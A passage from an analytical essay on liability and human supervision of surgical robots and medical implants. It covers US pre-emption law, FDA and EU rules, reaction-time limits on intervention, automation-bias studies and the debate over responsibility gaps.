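Courts disagree most about whether patients can sue a manufacturer for not reporting injuries to the FDA. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court in the western United States let a patient with an implanted pain pump argue that Medtronic should have told the FDA about known dangers. In 2017, another federal appeals court, covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected that kind of claim. Whether a patient's case goes to trial can therefore depend on the state.

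Parallel claims are also hard to prove, because the approved specifications are mostly confidential. A patient may need the company's documents to show that a device departed from its specifications, but the court may dismiss the case before the company has to produce them. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), an appeals court in Chicago recognised this problem and let a patient with a hip implant proceed without naming the exact specification. In the same year, another court dismissed hundreds of claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads, which tended to fracture, partly because the patients had not identified a specific federal requirement that the company had broken. Patients can still receive compensation despite pre-emption, as Medtronic agreed in the same month as that ruling to pay $268 million to settle claims over the leads.

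When applied to the machines in earlier sections, the two rulings give pacemaker patients the weaker claim, even though the pacemaker went through the stricter review. Defenders of *Riegel* would say that this is the point of a strict review, but a patient with an implant cannot negotiate over its risks, and a company that pays for fewer injuries has less reason to look for faults after approval. The FDA then has to press the company to look for them, and in Guidant's case it did not learn the truth in time.

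### What a patient has to prove

A patient whose claim is not pre-empted must still prove it. The usual claim against a surgeon is *malpractice*. The patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably careful surgeon in the same field, and that this caused the injury. A bad result is not enough, since any operation can have complications. Juries generally need another surgeon to explain what a careful one would have done.

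A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees, although many American surgeons are independent contractors and often fall outside this rule. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it lets an untrained surgeon use a robot or ignores the robot's overdue maintenance.

A patient who sues a manufacturer claims that the product was defective. The product may have a manufacturing defect, which can be limited to one unit, a design defect, which affects every unit, or inadequate warnings. In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury without making the product much worse or much more expensive.

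Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, the maker of a medical device normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's condition and can turn a technical risk into advice. The rule does not excuse a weak warning to the doctor. But a patient's claim is harder to win if the doctor already knew the danger, because a better warning would not have changed what the doctor did. The rule suits a pacemaker, which a doctor prescribes for one patient, better than a surgical robot, which a whole team uses. In Washington State, *Taylor v. Intuitive* added a duty to warn the hospital.

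Roland Mracek's lawsuit against Intuitive shows how much depends on expert evidence. During his prostate operation in Pennsylvania in 2005, the da Vinci displayed error messages and the team could not get it working, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. Mracek later suffered erectile dysfunction and pain. The malfunction was obvious, but he had no expert to say what was wrong with the robot or how its failure had caused his injuries, so the court ruled for the company without a trial. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2010.

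### One injury, two robots

In a hypothetical case, a patient is having a robot-assisted knee replacement in an American hospital. While shaping the top of the shin bone, the robot's cutter goes 5 millimetres past the back of the bone and damages the artery behind the knee. Surgeons repair the artery too late to save the lower leg. The robot has 510(k) clearance, so pre-emption does not protect its maker.

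In the first version, the surgeon moves the cutter by hand, and the robot arm only steadies it. The robot's record shows that the cutter went where the surgeon pushed it. The patient sues for malpractice, and the experts argue about whether a careful surgeon could have made the same cut. Damage to this artery is a known complication, so the surgeon may win. If so, the patient may still have a claim against the maker, and can point to other robots on the market that stop the tool at a boundary as examples of a safer design. The maker would answer that a boundary adds cost and depends on accurate registration, and that surgeons have cut this bone by hand for decades.

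In the second version, the surgeon approves a plan and the robot cuts by itself. Its record shows that the cutter followed its programmed path to within a fraction of a millimetre. The maker could still be liable, because the path itself could be wrong. If the plan on the screen visibly ran past the bone, the surgeon should not have approved it. If the software showed a safe cut but calculated a different one, the surgeon did not approve the cut the robot made, and the maker is the obvious defendant. If the plan was right but the leg had moved after registration, liability depends on whether staff skipped a check or the robot's movement monitor failed to detect the shift.

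The maker is likely to point out that the surgeon was holding a stop button. If the cutter advances at 10 millimetres a second, it covers the last 5 millimetres in half a second. In that time the surgeon would have to notice that the cutter had left the bone, which may not be visible, and press the button. A jury could reasonably find that the button gave no protection against this error, although it might decide differently if the surgeon had not been paying attention.

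| What the evidence shows | Surgeon moves the cutter | Robot cuts to an approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was a poor medical decision | Surgeon | Surgeon, if the error was visible in the plan |
| The cutter did not follow its command | Maker | Maker |
| The registration was wrong | Matters little, unless the surgeon relied on a picture from it | Hospital or surgeon if they skipped a check; maker if the robot missed a movement it should have detected |
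| The surgeon had too little training | Surgeon, and perhaps the hospital | The same, with training in planning now more important |
| Nobody can establish the cause | The patient probably loses | The patient probably loses, though some courts let a jury infer a defect |

A jury can also divide the blame. Suppose it sets the damages at $2 million and finds the maker 70% responsible and the surgeon 30%. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker owes $1.4 million and the surgeon $600,000. If the maker is insolvent, the patient gets only the surgeon's $600,000. Other states can make the surgeon pay the full $2 million, and the surgeon can then try to recover the maker's share from the maker. It is realistic to worry that a maker will be unable to pay, since the company behind ROBODOC had lost its insurance by the time German patients sued it.

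With the second robot, the dispute is therefore about the plan, the registration and the software rather than the surgeon's hand movements. The maker is more likely to be sued, but the case is slower and more expensive for the patient, who needs a software expert as well as a surgeon to give evidence.

### The FDA's draft guidance

Until recently the FDA had no general guidance on what evidence the maker of a surgical robot should submit. Its device centre announced a draft on 24 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page document sets out criteria for subjects including system stability and latency, the control of instrument motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

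Its scope is narrower than that list suggests. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article from Medmarc, which insures device companies, the draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft excludes autonomous robots, robotic catheters and any system whose console is outside the patient's operating room. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes the draft as covering robotic systems of all types, which is too broad given these exclusions.

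The draft therefore covers delay within the machine and the operating room, but not delay over a network, because it excludes remote systems. The FDA adds that some of its recommendations may also be relevant to remote and autonomous systems. A maker planning a long-distance version could sensibly start with the same tests of stability and position control, but would still have to work out for itself how much network delay the FDA will accept.

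The draft mostly deals with autonomy by excluding autonomous systems, which fits the FDA's older view. The agency's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* tells the public that a robotically assisted device is not really a robot, because it cannot operate without direct human control. That is a fair description of a da Vinci but a poor one of TSolution One, which the FDA has also cleared and which mills bone while the surgeon watches. The draft's word "supervision" might seem to cover such a machine, while "teleoperated" and the exclusion of autonomous systems seem to rule it out. The final version should make clear whether such machines are covered.

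The approval system sorts devices by risk and by resemblance to earlier ones. SAGES (2025), an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that the existing classes suit devices with fixed functions better than combinations of hardware and software that include AI. The FDA partly addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker describes future software changes and the agency reviews the plan once. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each. This helps with updates, but it does not settle whether a robot that learned to cut by training on recordings is substantially equivalent to one that follows a surgeon's hand movements.

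The guidance would probably not give makers the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. Its recommendations are not binding, so a court is unlikely to treat them as federal requirements. A patient's expert could still cite the guidance in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful company would test, and a company that had followed every recommendation could show that to the jury.

### Comments and the December workshop

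*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, asked in a letter of 23 November for guidance that is "more risk based and less prescriptive", in the words of Targeted News Service. In a separate letter, which Targeted News Service reported on 4 December, the Cure Coalition urged the agency to define how a maker can validate a test without animals and show that it is equivalent to an animal test.

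The makers have a point about prescriptive rules, because a test written for four arms and a console may not suit a different design. But fixed tests let the FDA and hospitals compare one robot with another, and a purely risk-based approach leaves each company to decide which risks to test. The request about animal tests seems easier to grant. Animal tests can reveal problems with bleeding and moving tissue that a rigid model would miss, so a maker that wants to replace these tests needs to know what the replacement must show.

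FDA held a separate meeting on remote and autonomous robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited makers, healthcare providers, patients and the public, in person and online, to describe their experience with such devices and help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned subjects, including policy for devices not yet on sale. Terminology matters because the boundary between supervision and autonomy determines which machines the September draft covers.

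RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and that developments in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The workshop collected views but did not itself create any rules for these robots. For now, a company with an autonomous robot has to agree with the FDA, case by case, on what evidence is needed.

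The FDA may finalize the draft guidance fairly soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalizing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Meanwhile, ARPA-H, a research agency in the same government department, is funding the machines that the draft leaves out. According to Medmarc, it will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including ones that treat strokes through the blood vessels.

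### Product liability in the European Union

European law has no equivalent of *Riegel*, so a patient can argue that a device's design is defective even if the device was certified for sale. Since 1985, a European directive has made manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless.

The European Court of Justice applied it to heart implants in a 2015 case against Boston Scientific, which had taken over Guidant. German health insurers wanted the company to pay for replacing Guidant pacemakers and defibrillators that belonged to groups with a known potential fault. Nobody had shown that these particular devices were faulty, but the Court held that such proof was unnecessary because a patient whose life depends on an implant may expect an especially high level of safety. If a group of such devices has an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat every device in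 the group as defective. The maker may also have to pay for the operation to replace a device if replacement is necessary. An American patient with an approved device would find it very hard to win on that basis.

The new Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether built into a machine or supplied separately. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole device, so the supplier of a robot's planning software could be sued.

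The maker also stays responsible for defects that arise later, as long as the product remains within its control. A bad update can count as a defect, and so can the lack of an update needed for safety. This matters for implants because the maker may keep updating them for ten years after the operation.

Several of the changes deal with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the patient has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

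In the knee example, a European patient could therefore ask the court to order the release of the robot's record and software documents. If the case is too complex to prove in the ordinary way, the maker may have to show that its software was not the cause. Mracek, who had a visible malfunction but no expert, might have done better under these rules, although he would still have needed some evidence that the failed robot had probably caused his injuries.

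The old rules will govern many cases for years because they still apply to products already on the market. A pacemaker sold in 2024 stays under the 1985 directive. If its maker sends it a faulty software update in 2027, the patient could argue that the update is a new product under the new directive. The argument seems reasonable, since software now counts as a product by itself, but courts have not ruled on it yet.

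The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while national law still governs the liability of doctors and hospitals. In Germany, the 2006 ruling on ROBODOC depended on what the doctors had told the patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient who blames the surgeon's supervision of a robot therefore cannot rely on the new presumptions.

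### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. It classes a medical device as "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess it and AI is either the device itself or one of its safety components. Most implants and surgical robots need such an assessment. But the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The Act would clearly cover a robot like SRT-H, which learned its movements from recordings, but probably not an ordinary pacemaker's timers or a da Vinci's joint calculations.

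The Act originally applied these high-risk duties to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards were not ready. The main duties are these:

| Who | Duties for high-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Manage risks throughout the product's life; use suitable training data; keep technical documents; build in automatic records; make human oversight possible; test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
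| Hospital | Follow the instructions; assign trained people to oversee the system; keep its records for at least six months; report serious incidents |

Under the oversight duty, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the machine safely. A stop button on a surgical robot would satisfy only part of this duty. The duty to keep records would also help with adaptive brain stimulation, where the device may have overwritten its data before a patient complains.

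Device makers have complained that they must satisfy two overlapping laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI mainly through device law. Supporters expect this to avoid duplicate paperwork, but critics worry that device law covers training data and human oversight in much less detail. The choice also affects liability. Breaching a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption of defect, so an injured patient would have fewer breaches to cite if there were fewer explicit rules.

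### Whether the surgeon should stay the default

Patients and courts usually look to the surgeon first, with good reason. The surgeon recommended the operation, examined the patient and chose to use the robot. A patient can identify the surgeon without seeing any software, and the surgeon or hospital normally has insurance. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives surgeons a reason to study the plan and refuse a robot they have not learned to use. In both the Newcastle and Taylor operations, a more cautious surgeon might have prevented the harm.

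The case against making surgeons pay is that this pressure works only on things they can change. A surgeon cannot inspect the robot's code or notice a calculation error that the screen doesn't show. Making the surgeon pay for that error would not prevent the next one, whereas the maker can compare records from every hospital and correct all the machines at once. Liability might also discourage surgeons from using a robot that is safer on average, because they would pay for its rare errors and get little credit for the injuries it avoids.

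Malpractice law in principle makes surgeons pay only for their own carelessness, as supporters of the present rule can point out. But a patient who can't get the robot's records may sue the surgeon because that is the only case a lawyer can afford to bring, and a surgeon without those records may struggle to show that the machine was at fault.

The law could instead make the hospital compensate the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The hospital has insurance, holds the records and signed the contract with the maker, so it is better placed than a patient to argue about software. But a small hospital may have too little bargaining power to stop a maker from using the purchase contract to shift the cost back to it. New Zealand goes further and compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault, but largely bars them from suing for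 damages. Patients avoid the dispute over causes, but someone else then has to put pressure on careless makers and hospitals.

The present default seems right for a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, as long as the maker has to hand over its records. If the robot cuts by itself, splitting the default between surgeon and maker would be fairer. The surgeon would answer for choosing the patient, for errors in the plan that a careful reader could have seen, and for failing to stop the robot when there was time. The maker would answer for any difference between the approved plan and the cut, unless it could show that someone else caused it.

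## The cases compared: when human supervision can prevent harm

A surgeon deserves blame for failing to stop a robot only if they had time to stop it. The time a person needs to intervene ranges from a fraction of a second at a da Vinci console to several days for a pacemaker alert that arrives on a Friday evening.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who or what acts | Who watches | Delay before a person can intervene | Can harm be undone? | Who answers |
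|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Doctor, through the settings | The device | Clinic, usually from a daily report | Hours to days | Some injuries heal, but a long pause can kill | Maker for the device, doctor for the settings, clinic for the alerts |
| Defibrillator and adaptive brain stimulator | Doctor, through the settings | The device | Patient, then clinic | Shock: usually too late. Stimulation: moments, once the patient notices | Shock: no. Stimulation: mostly, but not what the patient did meanwhile | Maker and doctor |
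| Perseverance | Scientists and planners | The rover | Ground team, after the drive | Usually hours; the signals' round trip alone takes about 25 minutes at the average distance | Often, if the rover stops early enough | NASA and JPL |
| Mars drives drafted by Claude | Mission team | Claude drafted the route, the rover drove it | Engineers before the drive, ground team after it | None before sending; at least 40 minutes during the drive | A bad draft, yes; a stuck rover, perhaps | NASA and JPL |
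| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon and bedside team | A fraction of a second | Sometimes, by further surgery | Surgeon and hospital; maker for faults and warnings |
| Long-distance surgery | Remote and local surgeons | Remote surgeon, through the robot | Both surgeons | Under a second for the remote surgeon; perhaps half a minute for a local takeover | Sometimes, by further surgery | In Japan, the local surgeon and hospital first |
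| Robots that cut by themselves | Surgeon, by approving a plan | The robot | Surgeon with a stop button | About a second, if the surgeon is attentive | Sometimes, by further surgery | Surgeon, hospital or maker, depending on the cause |

People set the goal in all seven cases, even where nobody is present when the machine acts. The cases differ most in their delays, but a long delay is harmless if the danger develops more slowly.

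### The time condition

Suppose that something starts to go wrong. A supervisor can prevent the harm only if

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command + time for it to take effect

The supervisor also has to choose an action that helps, so meeting this condition does not guarantee a good outcome.

If a pacemaker mistakes muscle signals for heartbeats and stops pacing, a patient who depends on it loses consciousness after roughly 10 seconds. If the device reports once a day, the clinic receives the report 12 hours later on average, far too late to prevent this. Someone then still has to read the report, and the patient has to travel to the clinic for reprogramming.

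A weakening battery in the same pacemaker gives people more time to act. Suppose it takes three months to go from the first alert to a dangerous voltage. If the clinic reads the alert after a weekend, takes a week to decide on a replacement and waits four weeks for the operation, it has used 38 of about 90 days. People can therefore supervise a pacemaker well for slow faults, but hardly at all for fast ones.

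Perseverance drives at about 93 metres an hour in its most autonomous mode, so it crosses the 15 metres its software examines ahead in just under 10 minutes. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, an order to stop arrives about 25 minutes after the rover photographs a hazard. By then the rover has driven about 39 metres, so a more attentive driver would not help. Once a rover is stuck and has stopped its wheels, however, the next danger may be months away, so engineers could spend 39 sols freeing Opportunity. Spirit's team failed to free it before the Martian winter, which was their deadline.

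Delays of milliseconds matter when a person supervises a surgical robot. *ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-armed research robot with a stop button for a supervisor. The camera's picture takes 68 milliseconds to reach the monitor. After someone presses the button, a tool moving at 10 millimetres a second travels another 0.72 millimetres, the distance it would cover in 72 milliseconds at that speed. The table shows how much time that leaves the supervisor if the tool is heading for an artery 5 millimetres away. Its first row assumes that stopping distance keeps shrinking in proportion to speed, as it nearly did in the tests.

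| Tool speed | Time until harm | Picture delay and stopping | Left to notice, decide and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm a second | 5 s | 0.14 s | 4.86 s |
| 10 mm a second | 0.5 s | 0.14 s | 0.36 s |
| 100 mm a second | 0.05 s | 0.15 s | None |

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light changes, and recognising a wrong cut is much harder than seeing a light. If the tool moved at 10 millimetres a second, the supervisor would probably be too late, and at 100 millimetres a second it would reach the artery before the screen showed the movement.

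The supervisor may also have to do more than stop the arm. The button on this robot freezes all three arms but does not switch off the generator that supplies the cutting current, which has its own switch. A supervisor could in principle freeze an instrument against tissue while it is still live.

A supervisor cannot see some errors as they happen, however quickly they react. A cut into a tumour, for example, may show up only in the laboratory, so Kilmer and colleagues had a person approve each of their kidney robot's plans beforehand. Checking a plan before the machine acts also allows more time. The engineers who reviewed Claude's route could take as long as they liked, and they found the weak point at the sand ripples. But reviewers can check only what the plan shows, and ROBODOC's plans showed bone but not muscle.

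### How well people supervise

In the August 2026 presentation that counts heart implants among autonomous devices, Agler lists six risks that autonomy can add to a medical device:

- The machine may carry out an error before the user can stop it.
- The patient may come to harm, for example through uncontrolled bleeding or a wrong dose.
- Users may distrust the machine and reject it when it is right.
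- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient.
- Clinicians may defer to the machine against their own judgement (automation bias).
- Users who interact less with the device may lose track of what it or the patient is doing (loss of situational awareness).

The second item results from the others. The first is a case where the time condition fails. Automation bias and lost awareness can make it fail even when the supervisor nominally had enough time, because the supervisor notices late or decides wrongly.

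*Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the suggestions did not come from a real system, and a product that was wrong almost a third of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust.

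Intensive-care doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six cases, a doctor chose doses of two treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if the system were about to give them automatically, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse, following a script, argued for the unsafe dose, the doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

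Several features of the ward experiment may explain the difference. The doctors had committed to a dose before they saw the machine's, the unsafe doses were extreme, and nobody was in a hurry. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%) and stopped or referred about as many unsafe recommendations. Asking a colleague is a good way to make up for inexperience on a ward, but a surgeon with half a second to press a button has no time to do so.

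The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a real system gave 10,000 recommendations, of which 1% were unsafe. At the same rates, doctors would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones, or roughly 35 false alarms for each unsafe one stopped. Most people would soon become less suspicious. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) also points out that people rely more on a more accurate system, so they are worse at catching its rare errors. Training and prompts to check have had little success so far. Some participants in earlier experiments looked at the information that contradicted the machine and still missed it.

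Surgeons can lose track of a situation even when the robot has no autonomy. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* reports a survey answered by 152 specialists and trainees in gynaecological cancer surgery. Of these, 32% agreed that their awareness during operations was worse in robotic surgery than in ordinary keyhole surgery. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons can become so absorbed in the console that they shut out the rest of the room, perhaps most while they are learning. The people at the bedside can make up for this, but the robot leaves them less to do, so their attention may drift too.

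The closest thing to a test of people taking over from automation at a surgical console used a driving game. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, fitted a steering wheel and pedals to a da Vinci console and recruited 15 people with driving licences. The simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participants looked away and typed a message on a phone. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In half of the runs, the pedestrian was safely on the pavement.

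The participants took about 2.7 seconds on average to first move the controls, which left almost no time to steer. Those who reacted faster did not crash less often, and years of driving experience made no measurable difference either. In the last two of the four scenarios, the people who crashed less could answer more questions about what had been around them, such as whether a car was coming the other way. The study was small, and across all four scenarios the link could have been due to chance. Still, it suggests that reacting quickly is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what is happening around them.

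People can notice a machine's errors sooner if it shows what it is about to do. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people watched a robot move objects and said "stop" when it went wrong. When the robot reached for the wrong object, they stopped it an average of 5.5 seconds after it began. When screens on its head also displayed the object it was aiming for, the average fell to 4.7 seconds. A surgical robot could similarly mark its next cut on the screen before making it.

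More skilled supervisors sometimes wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a robot as it explored an area, experienced operators gave the robot more time to solve its own problems than novices did. One moderately experienced participant sensibly waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. The same delay could be disastrous during surgery if a robot had a blade near an artery.

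There is little evidence on doctors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review, found that few studies of healthcare AI mention the problem of people losing touch with a task that a machine has taken over, and that researchers have not tracked it systematically over time. Nobody seems to have published how long a surgeon takes to stop an autonomous robot that is making a wrong cut, although a laboratory could measure this on artificial tissue.

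### Protection that does not wait for a person

Where the time condition fails, people can prevent harm only by acting beforehand. A pacemaker's upper rate limit, a defibrillator's second check before a shock and a rover's slip limit all work without human action at the time. A speed limit can also restore the condition. If the tool is 5 millimetres from an artery and an attentive supervisor needs half a second to react, the robot must move at less than about 7.8 millimetres a second. If the supervisor's attention has drifted and the reaction takes 2.7 seconds, as in the driving experiment, the limit falls to about 1.8 millimetres a second. Moving slowly can also cause harm, since a kidney without blood deteriorates while the robot works.

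*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the same thinking to a robot that helps with breast X-rays. Several of the dangers it identifies arise during transitions, when the robot operates as if the patient were still and ready, but the patient is tired or unsure. The proposed remedies include blocking movement until people have given the required confirmations, waiting for a set time after a change of posture, and slowing or pausing if the patient moves unexpectedly. A late or confused response then causes a delay instead of an injury.

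Agler's suggested remedies are all forms of testing: human-factors tests, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, checks of precision, and validation of the algorithm. None consists of a person watching the device in use. Human-factors testing does cover the supervisor, and for a robot with a stop button it should measure how long surgeons take to press the button when they don't expect to need it.

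Preparation can also help people decide faster. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) gave some of 31 surgeons and trainees a checklist for faults on a da Vinci Xi, while the rest used their usual methods. The group with the checklist resolved the third simulated fault 43% faster. A checklist would help most with faults that leave people minutes to respond, such as a stuck arm.

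### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for harm a machine causes. We normally hold the maker or operator responsible for what a machine does. But if the machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, and Matthias argues that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not predict. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

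This argument's main weakness is that it assumes responsibility requires foreseeing the particular act. Marino and Tamburrini replied in 2006 that the law already holds parents responsible for harm caused by children they supervised badly, though no parent can predict everything a child will do. Likewise, a company that chooses to sell a machine it knows is unpredictable can be held responsible for how well it tested the machine and what it told buyers.

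A defender of the gap can reply that this covers only carelessness. Even if the maker tested the robot thoroughly, the hospital trained its staff and the surgeon watched closely, the robot may still make a wrong cut for which nobody deserves blame. That seems right, but surgery already has complications that are nobody's fault, and the law can provide compensation without assigning blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: in blame, in explaining one's actions to those affected, in public accountability, and in people's sense of their duty to prevent harm. A hospital may be unable to name anyone who deserves blame for a robot's cut and still owe the patient an explanation.

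The cases give Matthias's argument little support so far. The Accolade pacemakers, the Guidant defibrillators and ROBODOC followed rules that people wrote, and usually several people could have done more to prevent harm. Claude's draft route was unpredictable, but the engineers who approved it had the time and knowledge to judge it. SRT-H, which learned its movements from recordings, fits the argument better, but it has not operated on a patient. The closest case to a real responsibility gap is a patient who gambles away his savings after his brain stimulator changes his judgement. The doctor, the maker and the patient may each have a good excuse, even if the stimulator has not learned anything.

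### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

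Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, expect surgeons to operate less and oversee more as robots become more autonomous, and warn against placing a disproportionate share of responsibility on any one party. A surgeon who mainly oversees could easily become a crumple zone, because someone can always say the surgeon should have pressed the stop button.

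Operators are sometimes at fault, and treating every criticism of the person nearest the machine as scapegoating would excuse carelessness. In the Newcastle operation, the surgeon controlled every movement and had turned down training, so he was not a crumple zone. It would still have been wrong to blame only him and ignore the hospital and the proctors.

But Elish's idea directs attention to how much control the operator had, and the time condition gives a way to check. Blaming the supervisor may be fair if they had the information and enough time to act. Otherwise the blame belongs with whoever arranged the supervision. By this test, the Japanese guidelines for remote surgery come close to creating a crumple zone, since they make the local surgeon answer in principle even for the remote surgeon's wrong cuts. So does the web page where a clinic has to notice that a pacemaker has stopped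 reporting, because the page shows this only after 14 days. If a patient collapses on day ten, the clinic will look negligent for missing something the page did not yet show.

### Meaningful human control at each level

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) states what a surgeon must be able to do at each level of autonomy to prevent both problems. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Ficuciello and colleagues use the levels proposed by Yang and colleagues but stop at level 3 because they consider levels 4 and 5 too remote to discuss usefully.

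| Level | What the surgeon must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct every movement and see whether the instrument does what the hand intended | da Vinci |
| 1 | Override the robot's corrections, with enough time and information to judge them | Robots that keep a hand-held tool inside a boundary |
| 2 | Watch the robot do a task and interrupt it promptly | ROBODOC, STAR |
| 3 | Understand the robot's proposed plans well enough to choose between them | STAR, when it proposes stitching plans |

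They add that the level of autonomy does not determine how closely the surgeon has to watch. A boundary that the robot learned to draw needs more frequent checking than one the surgeon drew. At level 2, they expect STAR to need closer supervision than ROBODOC, because STAR operates on bowel, which moves, while ROBODOC operates on bone held still by a clamp.

Under the proposal, a surgeon who neglected these duties may be responsible if proper supervision could have prevented the harm, while one who carried them out can show this and direct the inquiry to someone else. Ficuciello and colleagues also consider letting a future robot carry out a narrow task without a human veto in an emergency, such as a burst blood vessel in the brain, if waiting for a person would harm the patient more than the robot's errors would.

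They raise a serious objection to their own proposal. One reason to automate very fine surgery is to let less expert surgeons offer it, but that benefit disappears if only an expert can supervise the robot properly. They suggest that special training might help but leave the question open. The radiologists' results support the objection, since inexperienced readers gave in to wrong suggestions far more often than experienced ones. The intensive-care results support a partial answer, since junior doctors made up for their inexperience by asking for help. Supervisors would have time to do the same if the robot paused for approval before each cut, but not if it had to keep moving.

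The cases reveal two further weaknesses in the proposal. Ficuciello and colleagues treat ROBODOC as relatively easy to supervise because bone is rigid, but the worst injuries in the German trial were to the muscle around the bone. How hard a robot is to supervise depends on everything its tool can reach. They also say that no substantial questions of responsibility arise when the surgeon controls every movement. The Newcastle inquest and *Taylor v. Intuitive* concerned robots of that kind, yet both had to consider what hospitals, trainers or the maker should have done, since a surgeon can have full control over the instrument without being ready to use it.

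The proposal is more convincing on consent. Ficuciello and colleagues think patients may need to know how far the surgeon can override the robot. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, an interview study from 2026, all participants expected their surgeon to be in the room even while the robot did the work, and to step in if necessary. A hospital that tells patients "your surgeon can stop the robot at any time" should also say which errors the surgeon could stop in time to prevent harm.

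### Whether the level of autonomy predicts risk or blame

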